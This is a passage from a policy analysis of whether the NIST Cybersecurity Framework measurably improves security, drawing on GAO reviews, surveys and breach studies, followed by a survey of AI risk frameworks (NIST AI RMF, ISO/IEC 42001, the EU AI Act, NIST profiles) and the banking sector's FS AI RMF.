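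Adoption of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), better security practices and reduced harm each need separate evidence. A hospital can adopt the CSF by reorganizing its annual security report under the framework's headings without changing any security settings. It can also improve its login security and backups but still lose patient data through a careless supplier.

### How many organizations use it

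A 2014 law provides for regular GAO reviews of the CSF. GAO has focused on the nine federal agencies that lead the government's work with the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as the Treasury for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (February 2018) found that none of the nine agencies had measured how many organizations in its sector used the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), although 12 of the 16 sectors had guidance on using it. GAO's 2020 report of the same title found that two agencies had a method for measuring adoption and two more had started on one. The 2022 report, which counted by sector, found that agencies had determined adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four and done nothing in nine.

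The main obstacle to measuring the framework's effect on security is that it is voluntary, so organizations do not have to report whether they use it. Treasury officials told GAO that they could not compel banks to answer questions about it, and health officials said that COVID-19 and a rise in ransomware had strained their staff.

Even the three successes are weaker than they look:

- The Defense Department reported that about 95% of its contracts contained a clause requiring the controls in NIST's catalog for contractors. The clause shows what contractors promised to do, and in 2019 the department's inspector general had found that officials did not consistently track whether they did it.
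- Federal agencies have to use the CSF by presidential order, so the question there was how well they used it. In 2018 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rated 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk", partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.
- The EPA found that 146 water utilities had adopted the CSF, out of 264 that were eligible for its free assessments. The country has tens of thousands of water systems.

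Surveys give higher numbers for industry. The figures below come from NIST's page of endorsements, two agency polls that GAO describes, and the *Healthcare Cybersecurity Benchmarking Study 2024* (2024) by KLAS, a health care research firm.

| Survey | Respondents | Share using the CSF |
|---|---|---|
| Trade survey, 2017 | 343 security professionals, mostly in North America | 52% (some or all of it) |
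| CISA, 2019 | 100 small and midsize technology businesses | 63% |
| Department of Energy | Experts at 77 energy companies | 71% |
| KLAS, 2023 | 58 health care organizations | 71% (57% as their main framework) |

People who know a framework are more likely to answer questions about it, so these shares are probably higher than the true figures for whole industries. When the Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 food-sector representatives, it received too few answers to use. By January 2025, after several more attempts, it had concluded that the extent of adoption was unknown because organizations were unwilling to share the information.

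Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as using the CSF. A company that borrows the framework's vocabulary for board meetings and one that assesses itself against every subcategory each year can both say they use it.

Download counts are worse evidence of adoption because they don't distinguish a student or a consultant from a power company. According to NIST, people had downloaded the CSF more than 1.7 million times by 2022. The Department of Energy counted 1,940 organizations that had downloaded the toolkit for C2M2, its own maturity model, but GAO did not accept this as proof that any of them had adopted the CSF.

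### Whether practice changed

All 12 organizations that GAO interviewed for its 2020 review used the CSF at least partly and reported some benefit, such as a clearer view of their risks. But no agency had collected figures for a whole sector, so GAO recommended that all nine do so. By 2025 it had closed seven of the nine recommendations as implemented. The results that satisfied it vary a great deal in quality:

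| Sector | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Security activities that 146 utilities reported carrying out | Rose from 38% to 50% | Volunteers who also received expert help |
| Defense suppliers | Practices of companies that took a government review more than once | Improved by 42% on average | Leaves out companies that never came back |
| Hospitals | Share of the CSF that hospitals said they covered | 70.7% | No earlier figure to compare it with |
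| Several sectors | Flaws known to be in use by attackers, on networks that CISA scans | Fell between April 2022 and June 2023 | No comparison with networks outside the program |
| Food | None | "Unknown" | Organizations would not share information |

The water figures are the best evidence that organizations do more about security after working with the CSF, because the EPA assessed the same utilities three times. The gain was 12 percentage points, which GAO describes as an increase of about 32%. But the EPA's program also gave each utility an action plan, and free advice based on a different checklist might have achieved as much.

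CISA's automated scans look for flaws from outside an organization, so the results don't depend on the organization's own account. But organizations also learn from the scans what to fix, which could explain the decline even if the framework had no effect.

A hospital with a high coverage score can still be insecure, because coverage is an average over many outcomes and an attacker may need only one gap. In the analysis behind the hospital figure, HHS, the federal health department, also reported that 96% of hospitals admitted running outdated software with known vulnerabilities, including on medical devices. Progress can also be slow. Among 25 organizations that took part in KLAS's study two years running, average coverage of the CSF rose from 69% to 72%.

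Records of what companies buy are much less encouraging than surveys. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial database of installed products and sorted the security products by the five functions the CSF had before 2024. Only 2% of business sites had a product for every function. This figure exaggerates the gap, because the CSF specifies outcomes, and an organization can achieve many of them with a written plan or a trained employee. The database also listed just eight products under Identify, all for keeping track of equipment, and fewer than 4% of firms had one. A company that kept its inventory in a spreadsheet would have been counted as having nothing for that function.

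Finance has the most elaborate sector version of the CSF, but the government has no figure for adoption or improvement there. Treasury announced in January 2023 that it would develop measures with the industry, but two years later it had set no date for finishing them. In an earlier letter to the department, GAO was still asking for a way to determine adoption. In its June 2026 letter to the Treasury secretary, *Priority Open Recommendations*, GAO complains more generally that the sector's cybersecurity plan is out of date and has no way to measure progress.

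Some agencies doubt that measuring adoption is worthwhile. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) found that none of the lead agencies for manufacturing, energy, health care and transportation had determined how widely organizations followed NIST's advice on ransomware. By July 2026 only the health department had done so. The Department of Transportation refused, arguing that a survey would give only a "snapshot in time" and that it could not verify what companies volunteered. The first objection is weak, because repeating the survey would show a trend. The second is a real problem that a longer questionnaire would not solve.

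### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing breaches at organizations that use the CSF with breaches at organizations that do not can overstate or understate the framework's effect on security.

Suppose that the CSF has no effect at all. Of 200 companies, 100 have large security budgets and a 10% chance of a breach each year, and 100 have small budgets and a 30% chance. The companies with money and staff adopt the framework first:

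| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Large budget | 80 companies, 8 breaches | 20 companies, 2 breaches |
| Small budget | 20 companies, 6 breaches | 80 companies, 24 breaches |
| All | 14 breaches per 100 | 26 breaches per 100 |

Companies that adopted the cybersecurity framework have little more than half as many breaches as those that did not, entirely because of their larger budgets. The comparison could also be biased against the framework, since large companies attract more attackers.

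Suppose the CSF works and the two groups are otherwise identical. Each year, 100 companies without it suffer 20 breaches and 100 companies with it suffer 15. But companies that follow the framework also monitor their networks. If adopters notice 80% of their breaches and the others notice half, the adopters report 12 breaches and the others 10. A researcher who relied on the reports would conclude that the framework made security worse, even though it prevented a quarter of the breaches.

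Timing is another problem. Hajizada and colleagues matched each of 102 US organizations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 to a similar one that had not. In 2018, both groups had products for about 1.5 of the five CSF functions. By 2022, the attacked organizations had products for 2.4 and the others for 1.9. Data from 2022 alone would show that firms with broader CSF coverage were more likely to have been attacked, even though the attacks came before the difference in coverage.

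In the 2018 figures, firms that were about to be attacked had as many functions covered as other firms, which gives no sign that broader coverage protected anyone. This evidence is weak because the sample is small and a company may own a product without using it well.

### What studies of breaches have found

The best attempt to get around these problems, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, studies security controls rather than the CSF itself. It uses a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms from 2020 and 2021, which asked which of 20 controls they had in place and whether they had dealt with a cyberattack in the past year. In the raw data, firms with more controls reported more attacks.

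The economists therefore looked for something that led firms to adopt more measures but was not a reaction to an attack. They chose the answer to another question in the survey, about a cybersecurity directive that Israel's government had issued in 2017. Of the 993 firms that knew of the directive, 384 said they had fully implemented it:

| | Fully implemented | Did not fully implement |
|---|---|---|
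| Average number of measures | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Dealt with an attack in the past year | 42% | 49% |

The first group had 1.1 more measures, and its attack rate was 7 percentage points lower, or about 6 points for each extra measure. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, Gandal and colleagues estimated the effect at 4.7 points per measure. For a large firm that sells online and uses cloud services, going from 13 measures to 18 would cut the chance of an attack from 81% to 58%.

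That would be a large benefit, but the estimate is uncertain. The method attributes the whole difference between the groups to the extra measures. Firms that follow a directive of more than 140 pages may also train their staff better or choose their suppliers more carefully, which would make the estimate too high. Gandal and colleagues note that some firms may have implemented the directive after an attack, which would make it too low. The range of plausible values is also wide, from a reduction of about 10 points per measure to an increase of about 1.

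The outcome is also a loose measure of harm because the survey counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Only about a tenth of the firms that had dealt with an attack reported any damage. The survey also left out finance and health care, which other Israeli authorities regulate.

Gandal and colleagues also review earlier work, with differing results. In a 2017 study of US hospitals, those that invested in security were more likely to have a breach. In a 2014 study, hospitals that invested before suffering a breach were less likely to have one later. Both results would be expected if some hospitals buy security because of a breach. A study of Norwegian power grid operators comes closer to testing a framework. It found mixed results on whether certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 had improved their technical security.

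### What insurance premiums can show

Supporters of the CSF in health care often cite slower growth in insurance premiums. In KLAS's 2024 study, the 30 organizations that used the CSF as their main framework reported an average increase of 6% in their cyber insurance premiums, compared with 18% for 22 others. Growth was therefore two-thirds lower for CSF users, although the American Hospital Association (2024) told its members it was "one-third lower."

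The difference could easily be due to chance, because premium increases vary so much between hospitals. HHS found that premiums rose by 46% on average in 2021, but by more than 100% at five of the 56 hospitals it had data for. If premiums had doubled at just two of the 22 organizations in KLAS's comparison group, the other 20 would have had an average increase of 9.8%, and most of the gap would disappear. KLAS did not publish a test of statistical significance.

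The *Healthcare Cybersecurity Benchmarking Study 2025* (Low and Walker, 2025) found the same pattern among 69 organizations, which makes a fluke less likely. But budgets could still explain the pattern in both surveys, since a hospital that can afford to organize its security around the CSF can probably afford better security in general.

A hospital can also keep its premium down by buying less coverage. A discount for CSF users is good evidence that they suffer less harm if insurers offer it because those customers have made fewer claims, but it is no evidence if insurers simply assume that a well-known framework helps. Insurers could check whether CSF users make fewer claims by comparing the security questionnaires that customers fill in when they apply with their later claims.

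The studies' sponsors have an interest in the answer. They include the American Hospital Association and Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals. In a newsletter from the HHS 405(d) Program (2023), which promotes security practices for health care, Censinet's chief executive described the company's benchmarking study as a primary source for the HHS hospital analysis. GAO accepted that analysis as the health department's measurement of CSF adoption, so the hospital surveys and the government's figure are not independent of each other.

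### What would settle the question

These studies are too small or too indirect to detect even a useful effect, so they are not evidence that the CSF does not work. Suppose 10% of companies suffer a serious breach each year and the CSF prevents a quarter of these. A researcher would need about 2,000 adopters and 2,000 comparable non-adopters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year of data, whereas KLAS's premium comparison had 52 organizations.

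A large sample is not enough if the two groups differ in budget or monitoring. A better design uses a law that pushes some organizations, but not similar ones, toward a framework at a known date. Researchers then compare how breaches change in the two groups, which cancels out any initial difference between them. Economists have used this design to study state laws that require companies to notify people of a breach, which took effect in different years. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and their estimates were precise enough to count as evidence of no effect.

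The state safe-harbor laws could serve the same purpose for the CSF, since they also date from different years. None of the earlier studies that Gandal and colleagues or Hajizada and colleagues review uses them this way. However, the laws only encourage adoption, so the effect on breaches may be too small to detect unless many companies responded. Companies that do business in several states are also hard to assign to one state.

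Texas allows a sharper comparison because its law gives a legal advantage for adopting a framework only to companies with fewer than 250 employees. Companies with 240 and 260 employees face much the same attackers, so if breaches became less common just below the limit but not just above it, the law would be the most likely reason. Researchers would need several years of data and a count of attacks that does not depend on how closely each company watches its own network.

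Bank regulators may be able to answer this question sooner. The OCC had its examiners apply the old assessment tool at every national bank, and since 2022 banks have had to notify their regulators of serious incidents. If the OCC kept the results, it could check whether banks with stronger ratings later had fewer incidents than lower-rated banks of the same size and type. Because examination records are confidential, it would have to do the analysis itself or give researchers access.

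## What the general AI frameworks give sectors to adapt

When banks began writing their version of the CSF in 2016, the framework was finished and assessors had used the control catalogs behind it for years. A sector adapting a general AI framework today has less to build on. The main American text is under revision, an international standard and a European law address many of the same topics, and there is no agreed test for many of the outcomes these documents describe.

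### The AI Risk Management Framework

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write a framework for AI, and NIST released it on January 26, 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. The framework's definition of an AI system covers both a chatbot and a formula that scores loan applications.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

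- validity and reliability: it does its intended job, and does it consistently
- safety: it does not endanger people or property
- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountability and transparency: people can find out how it works and who answers for it
- explainability: people can understand how it reached a result and what the result means
- privacy: it protects personal information
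- fairness: its developers and users keep harmful bias under control

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) deals mainly with security and resilience. An AI system can have some trustworthiness characteristics and lack others, and improving one can weaken another. For example, a more accurate model may be harder to explain. NIST leaves organizations to decide how to handle those trade-offs.

The framework's Core has the same three levels as the CSF's, with four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories. A bank could apply it to a model that scores loan applications roughly like this:

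| Function | Subcategories | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | Decide who answers for the model and who can stop its use |
| Map | 18 | Describe what the model is for and which applicants it could harm |
| Measure | 22 | Test accuracy, security and fairness, and record the results |
| Manage | 13 | Decide which problems to fix first, watch the model in use, switch it off if necessary |

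Govern applies to the whole organization, and the other three functions can apply to one system at a time. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory. The AI RMF has no tiers, so an organization that wants to grade the rigor of its risk management has to find a scale elsewhere.

NIST published its own profile of the framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, on July 26, 2024. The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation (stating false things with confidence), leaks of personal data, and easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons. It suggests about 200 actions, each listed under a subcategory of the AI RMF. Because the profile addresses a technology rather than a sector, a bank and a hospital get the same list and must each decide which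 actions matter most.

### A standard that auditors can certify, and a law

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. Its main clauses follow the pattern of the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. They require leaders to adopt a policy and the organization to assess its risks and the possible effects of its AI systems on people, then audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, information for users and relations with suppliers. The organization states in writing which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

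An outside auditor can certify the result, whereas NIST offers no certification for the AI RMF. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own system, not whether a particular model is accurate or fair, so two certified companies may use different controls and accept different levels of risk.

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Suppliers of those systems must manage risks, use good data, keep records, allow for human oversight and ensure adequate accuracy. Most other AI faces only transparency duties or none. The Act covers much of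 banking and health care, but it excludes systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes, so it applies to almost nothing that a defense ministry does with AI.

| Start date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
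| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

EU negotiators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the Act states those requirements in general terms and European standards bodies were late in writing the standards that supply the technical detail. Once the EU officially recognizes those standards, a supplier that follows them is presumed to meet the matching requirements. European lawmakers faced the same gap between required outcomes and specific controls that sector profiles try to fill.

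### Fewer agreed tests

For each of its outcomes, the 2014 CSF listed sections of established documents such as SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001. The banks that wrote the CRI Profile could therefore condense expectations that examiners already held. Much of the equivalent material for AI is still in draft. NIST took comments on a general evaluation method, the TEVV-Athlon framework, until October 6, 2026, and its Zero Drafts project released a first draft of templates for documenting AI systems only in July. On November 24 it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. ("SI" is the federal government's new name for AI.)

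GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defense. The experts it consulted also criticized outdated frameworks and fragmented regulation. The assessment covers only one use of AI, but one where testers have clear measures of success, such as whether an attack got through. Agreement on criteria is harder to reach for uses where success is a matter of judgment.

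Generative models are hard to assess partly because they can respond differently to identical inputs. An assessor can check a two-factor login rule by trying to sign in a few times without the second factor. But if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, an assessor who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Two assessors can therefore honestly follow the same procedure and reach opposite findings. An assessor would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

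Testing cannot settle every disagreement. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay, and a model approves exactly those 130. The model makes no errors in either group, but it approves 80% of the first and 50% of the second. A bank could meet the AI RMF's subcategory on fairness with a test that compares either errors or approval rates. Choosing between them means deciding what fairness requires, which is a question for law and policy.

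This weakens one of the firmer lessons from cybersecurity, that authorities with the same requirement have little excuse for refusing each other's assessments. Where nobody has settled how to test a model, a regulator may have good reason to reject another's finding. The lack of settled tests also limits what a sector can gain by breaking outcomes into diagnostic statements. For example, an assessor can mark "The organization tests its model for bias" as met or not met, but the mark means little until the sector chooses a test.

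Sectors are better placed to deal with older kinds of AI. Banks were validating statistical models, and medical device makers were testing diagnostic software, long before NIST published the AI RMF. These sectors have more experience than NIST in those areas, so the general framework ought to adapt some of their practices.

### Harm without an attacker

Most cybersecurity outcomes concern keeping intruders out and recovering when they get in. But an AI system can do harm while working as designed, for instance by rejecting creditworthy applicants or missing a disease in patients unlike those in its training data. Its performance can also change without a break-in, because the data may shift over time.

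*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, compares AI failures across critical infrastructure. When a model fails at a bank, a customer might get an unneeded fraud alert, but when an AI control system fails at a utility, the power might go out. The comparison understates the harm a bank's model can do, since a faulty lending model can keep a family from buying a house. But the paper is right that the same technical fault leads to different harms in different sectors, and that a single threshold for acceptable error would suit few of them.

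Many of the differences between bank regulators' cybersecurity expectations had no basis in risk, but a larger share of the differences between sectors' AI expectations will. A model that misses one case in 50 could be acceptable for sorting customer complaints and unacceptable for detecting strokes. Fair-lending laws, medical device safety rules and the law of armed conflict also protect different people from different harms. Tailoring is therefore easier to justify for AI than it was for logins, though an authority should still have to explain each difference.

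The case for leaving adoption voluntary is weaker for AI frameworks than for the CSF. A bank that ignores the CSF risks losing its own money to thieves, so it has some reason to adopt the framework without a regulator's pressure. A bank whose model wrongly rejects one applicant in 20 loses a little business, but most of the harm falls on the applicants, who usually don't learn that the model was wrong. Researchers trying to measure whether an AI framework reduced harm would therefore have even fewer known cases to count than those who study breaches.

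### One model in every sector

Banks and hospitals have long shared suppliers, including cloud companies. General-purpose models extend this sharing. A single model can draft a bank's letters, summarize a hospital's records and sort a military unit's reports, so a flaw in it can affect all three at once.

Experience with the CSF suggested that an industry was the natural group to write a profile, since its members faced similar risks under the same regulators. For AI, that is true of how a system is used, but the training data, built-in safeguards and developer's tests are the same whichever industry uses it. If three sector versions each included their own questions for the developer, they would recreate the overlap that companies complained about to the White House.

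But a developer cannot take responsibility for every use. According to NIST, AI risks arise partly from how an organization uses a system, who operates it and in what setting. A hospital, for example, can find out more easily than the developer whether its nurses trust a summary too readily. The EU divides responsibility in a similar way. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build products on them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Suppliers of high-risk systems remain responsible for the finished product.

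### Four projects still under way

NIST is revising the AI RMF and preparing three other documents that sectors are likely to use alongside it.

| Project | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF revision | The whole framework | In progress as of August 2026 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | All seven characteristics, in essential industries | Concept note, April 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity of AI, with AI and against AI | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST was reviewing comments in November 2026 |
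| Control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Outline of one overlay, as of December 2026 |

The revision of the AI RMF began when the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One of Govern's six categories covers diversity and inclusion in the workforce, so sectors that copied the whole Core will have to reconsider at least that category. A subcategory on the environmental impact of AI may also change. The instruction does not mention fairness or bias, which matter more to lenders and hospitals, but NIST could change those passages too. Before revising the CSF, by contrast, NIST asked the public what needed to change.

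*Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), NIST's concept note of April 7, outlines a profile that would cover all critical infrastructure, including finance, health care and defense suppliers. One aim is "harmonizing and bridging definitions for key terms". This is needed because the same term can mean different things in different sectors. To a banker, validating a model means checking independently that it works as the bank intends, while a device maker validates a product by showing that it meets its users' needs. Sheh and Stanley also ask for examples of confusion and contradiction in existing guidance, which would give NIST a list of the conflicts practitioners meet.

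The concept note leans toward industries with physical equipment. It lists requirements that suit a power plant, including deterministic behavior (the same input always gives the same output), fail-safe operation and the ability to degrade gracefully when something breaks. Large language models, which banks and hospitals are adopting, are generally not deterministic, so NIST will have to either exempt some uses or write different guidance for different sectors within one profile. GAO's experts faced a similar problem. One of the 16 policy options in its November report is to restrict unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it, but the same report found no accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do.

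*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), is closer to the CSF. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and thwarting attackers who use AI. Within each area, the draft goes through the outcomes of CSF 2.0 and notes what AI changes, which is often nothing. For example, encrypting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is no different from encrypting any other stored file.

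NIST received more than 1,400 comments, and two of the disputes resemble those over the CSF. For outcomes that AI does not affect, the draft used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Commenters warned that companies in regulated industries could read this as a new expectation that conflicts with their regulators' existing requirements. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session in April, proposes saying instead that NIST identified no considerations specific to AI.

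The other dispute was over the draft's ranking of each outcome as high, moderate or foundational priority, which many commenters found unclear. NIST said it would prefer to drop the rankings, arguing that priorities differ between health care, retail and critical infrastructure, and that a company using both this profile and a sector profile could face two conflicting rankings. Companies would settle such conflicts in different ways, and organizations in one sector might then lose the common vocabulary that profiles are supposed to provide.

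Leaving out rankings is sensible for a document meant for everyone, but it also removes the part that would tell a small company where to start. Small banks similarly lost their graded levels when regulators withdrew the assessment tool. Sectors will probably add their own rankings, so the differences will reappear in the sector versions. NIST had planned to publish a full public draft in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting.

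The control overlays are the most detailed of the four projects. An overlay adapts a set of controls to a particular situation, and NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST's January 2026 outline assumes that an organization already applies the standard SP 800-53 controls for systems of moderate importance, so an overlay covers only what AI adds. The outline gives 11 sample controls. It rewords none of them but would add explanation to all 11. For vulnerability scanning, it would also recommend a value that organizations otherwise choose themselves.

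This is the most promising design for limiting fragmentation. Federal agencies and the cloud companies that serve them already use the catalog, so the vocabulary and structure would stay the same. If NIST recommends more values than the sample suggests it will, those values could also prevent conflicts like the one GAO found among four agencies' lockout limits.

The overlays cover only security, however. One of the outline's two examples is a program that screens job applicants' résumés and learns from later hires. An employer could apply the overlay fully, protecting the program from tampering and its data from theft, and the program could still reject good candidates because of where they went to school.

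The schedule has slipped twice. NIST first aimed to publish a draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and then by the end of June 2026. It plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The outline links its controls to codes in NIST's 2025 catalog of attacks on AI, but on November 9, 2026, NIST released a new draft of that catalog under a different publication number. A sector that wrote its own version from the outline would already need to check its references to the catalog.

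### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order applies to new documents and does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. For now, SI includes everything that federal law defines as AI.

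NIST began to switch within a day, but it now uses both terms. It renamed the Cyber AI Profile the Cyber SI Profile on the project page but not in the draft. NIST renamed the overlay project on October 20. Its *Super intelligence* topic page has a menu entry for the "AI Risk Management Framework". GAO, which works for Congress rather than the president, still used "AI" in November. ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's law and state laws also use "AI", and Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from all of them.

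In SP 800-53, "SI" is already the code for the System and Information Integrity family of controls. The overlay outline includes several of these controls, such as SI-04 on system monitoring, so under the project's new name "SI" will have two meanings in the same table.

As long as the definition stays the same, this is a nuisance but doesn't change what anyone has to do. A mapper using NIST's own method could record "SI" and "AI" as equal in meaning though not in wording. Misreading is a bigger risk. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost everything. One of NIST's examples of "predictive SI", however, is a program that estimates when a machine will need repair. A hospital manager who sees a document about super intelligence could reasonably assume it doesn't apply to the hospital's appointment software.

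The definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition of SI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Only Congress can write the new definition into law. If it chose a narrower one, such as one covering only the most capable models, a federal profile for SI would no longer apply to the scoring formulas and diagnostic tools that banks and hospitals have used for years, but an older profile for AI still would.

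## Banking: one industry framework and several supervisors

Finance already has its own version of the AI RMF. On February 19, 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF). The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), the nonprofit behind the banks' CSF profile, built it with more than 100 financial institutions. By early November, bank supervisors had issued three texts relevant to the same AI systems. None of the four is a binding rule, but a bank that follows one still has to satisfy people who work from the others.

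### What the Treasury released

The framework came out of a partnership between the Treasury, other financial regulators and the FSSCC, the industry's coordinating council. KPMG, a consulting firm, helped write the framework, and its guide *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) lists community banks, credit unions, insurers, multinational banks and NIST among the participants. The Independent Community Bankers of America commented throughout the drafting, according to Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*.

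The Treasury published a glossary, the AI Lexicon, on the same day. The department's press release, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, attributes some of the difficulty in governing and supervising AI to inconsistent terminology. The terms in the Lexicon include AI model, AI system, generative AI and agentic AI, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2026). Agentic AI is, roughly, software that can take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as produce text.

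A definition like that one affects what a bank reports. If an examiner asks for a list of agentic systems, a bank that counts only software acting without human approval will list fewer than a bank that counts every program able to act, even if both own the same products. A glossary can remove that difference only if examiners and suppliers use it too.

The Treasury plans further documents on identity, fraud, explainability and data practices.

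### Four stages of adoption

A bank starts with a questionnaire about six subjects: the business impact of its AI, governance, how it deploys the technology, its use of outside suppliers' AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of the data involved. For each subject, it picks the statement closest to its current practice. The answers place the whole institution in one of four stages, which determines how many control objectives apply. Each control objective describes a policy, process or step that reduces an AI risk. The counts below come from *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the accounting firm Schneider Downs.

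| Stage | Typical use of AI | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions, no modern AI | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks that involve no customers and no sensitive data | 126 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but not critical decisions | 193 |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions, across the institution | 230 |

A small bank that buys its first modern AI tool, such as a program that summarizes internal documents, goes from 21 objectives to 126, the largest increase between any two stages. If collecting the evidence for each objective took two hours, which is only an assumption, the work would grow from 42 hours to 252, and a bank at the last stage would need 460. Neither the Treasury's announcement nor KPMG's guide reports how long the framework takes or how many institutions use it.

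Placing a bank in a stage takes judgment. KPMG describes the Evolving stage as involving "high-risk production applications" but says AI does not make critical business decisions at that stage, so a bank that uses AI to screen payments for fraud has to decide whether blocking a payment is critical. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* calls the questionnaire subjective, warns that people within one firm may answer it differently, and advises a bank in doubt to lean toward the later stage so that it does not miss essential controls. A bank choosing between the first two stages would take on 105 more objectives by following that advice.

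The names of the stages may also confuse bankers who remember the old assessment tool, in which "minimal" was a level of risk and "evolving" a level of maturity. In the new framework, both words describe how much AI a bank uses, so a bank at the Embedded stage may have excellent safeguards or hardly any.

### From 72 subcategories to 230 objectives

The AI RMF's first subcategory, which CRI labels GV-1.1, reads "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." CRI places control objectives under each subcategory, usually three to five. The first under GV-1.1, GV-1.1.1, requires the organization to identify and monitor the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply to its AI and build them into its policies, procedures and operations. The organization must also update its governance documents and keep checking that it complies as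 the requirements change.

This is more specific than NIST's sentence, but an assessor would still struggle to mark it as met or not met. A bank could keep an excellent list of AI laws without changing any of its procedures in response. The text also isn't specific to banking, since "sector requirements" can mean any sector's, and a hospital could adopt GV-1.1.1 unchanged.

The banking detail has to come from the material around the objectives. The companion Control Objective Reference Guide gives five sample controls for each objective, 1,150 in all, and examples of evidence a bank could show. CRI does not guarantee that these samples will satisfy a regulator or an auditor.

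The expansion differs by function:

| Function | AI RMF subcategories | Control objectives | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
| Map | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| Measure | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Manage | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |
| All | 72 | 230 | 3.2 |

The overall ratio of objectives to subcategories is close to the CRI Profile's three diagnostic statements for each CSF subcategory. Govern holds about a quarter of NIST's subcategories but more than a third of the banks' objectives, much as the Profile has far more on oversight and policy than on technology. Measure, which covers model testing, has the most subcategories but one of the lowest ratios, perhaps because the industry could agree on few tests.

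The ratios are similar, but the text came from different sources. CRI condensed the Profile from existing regulatory expectations. Supervisors had written much less about AI, so the industry probably had to supply more of the detail in the FS AI RMF. CRI also kept closer to NIST's structure this time. The Profile added functions, while the FS AI RMF adds only material below the subcategories, so a company that already follows the AI RMF can find its place in the banks' version immediately.

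### New guidance on models, without the newest models

Supervisors had one long-standing text to build on, the joint guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans and estimate losses. The Fed's version of the guidance, SR 11-7, set out how banks should govern, validate and document these models. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, nearly every bank's program for managing model risk rested on it.

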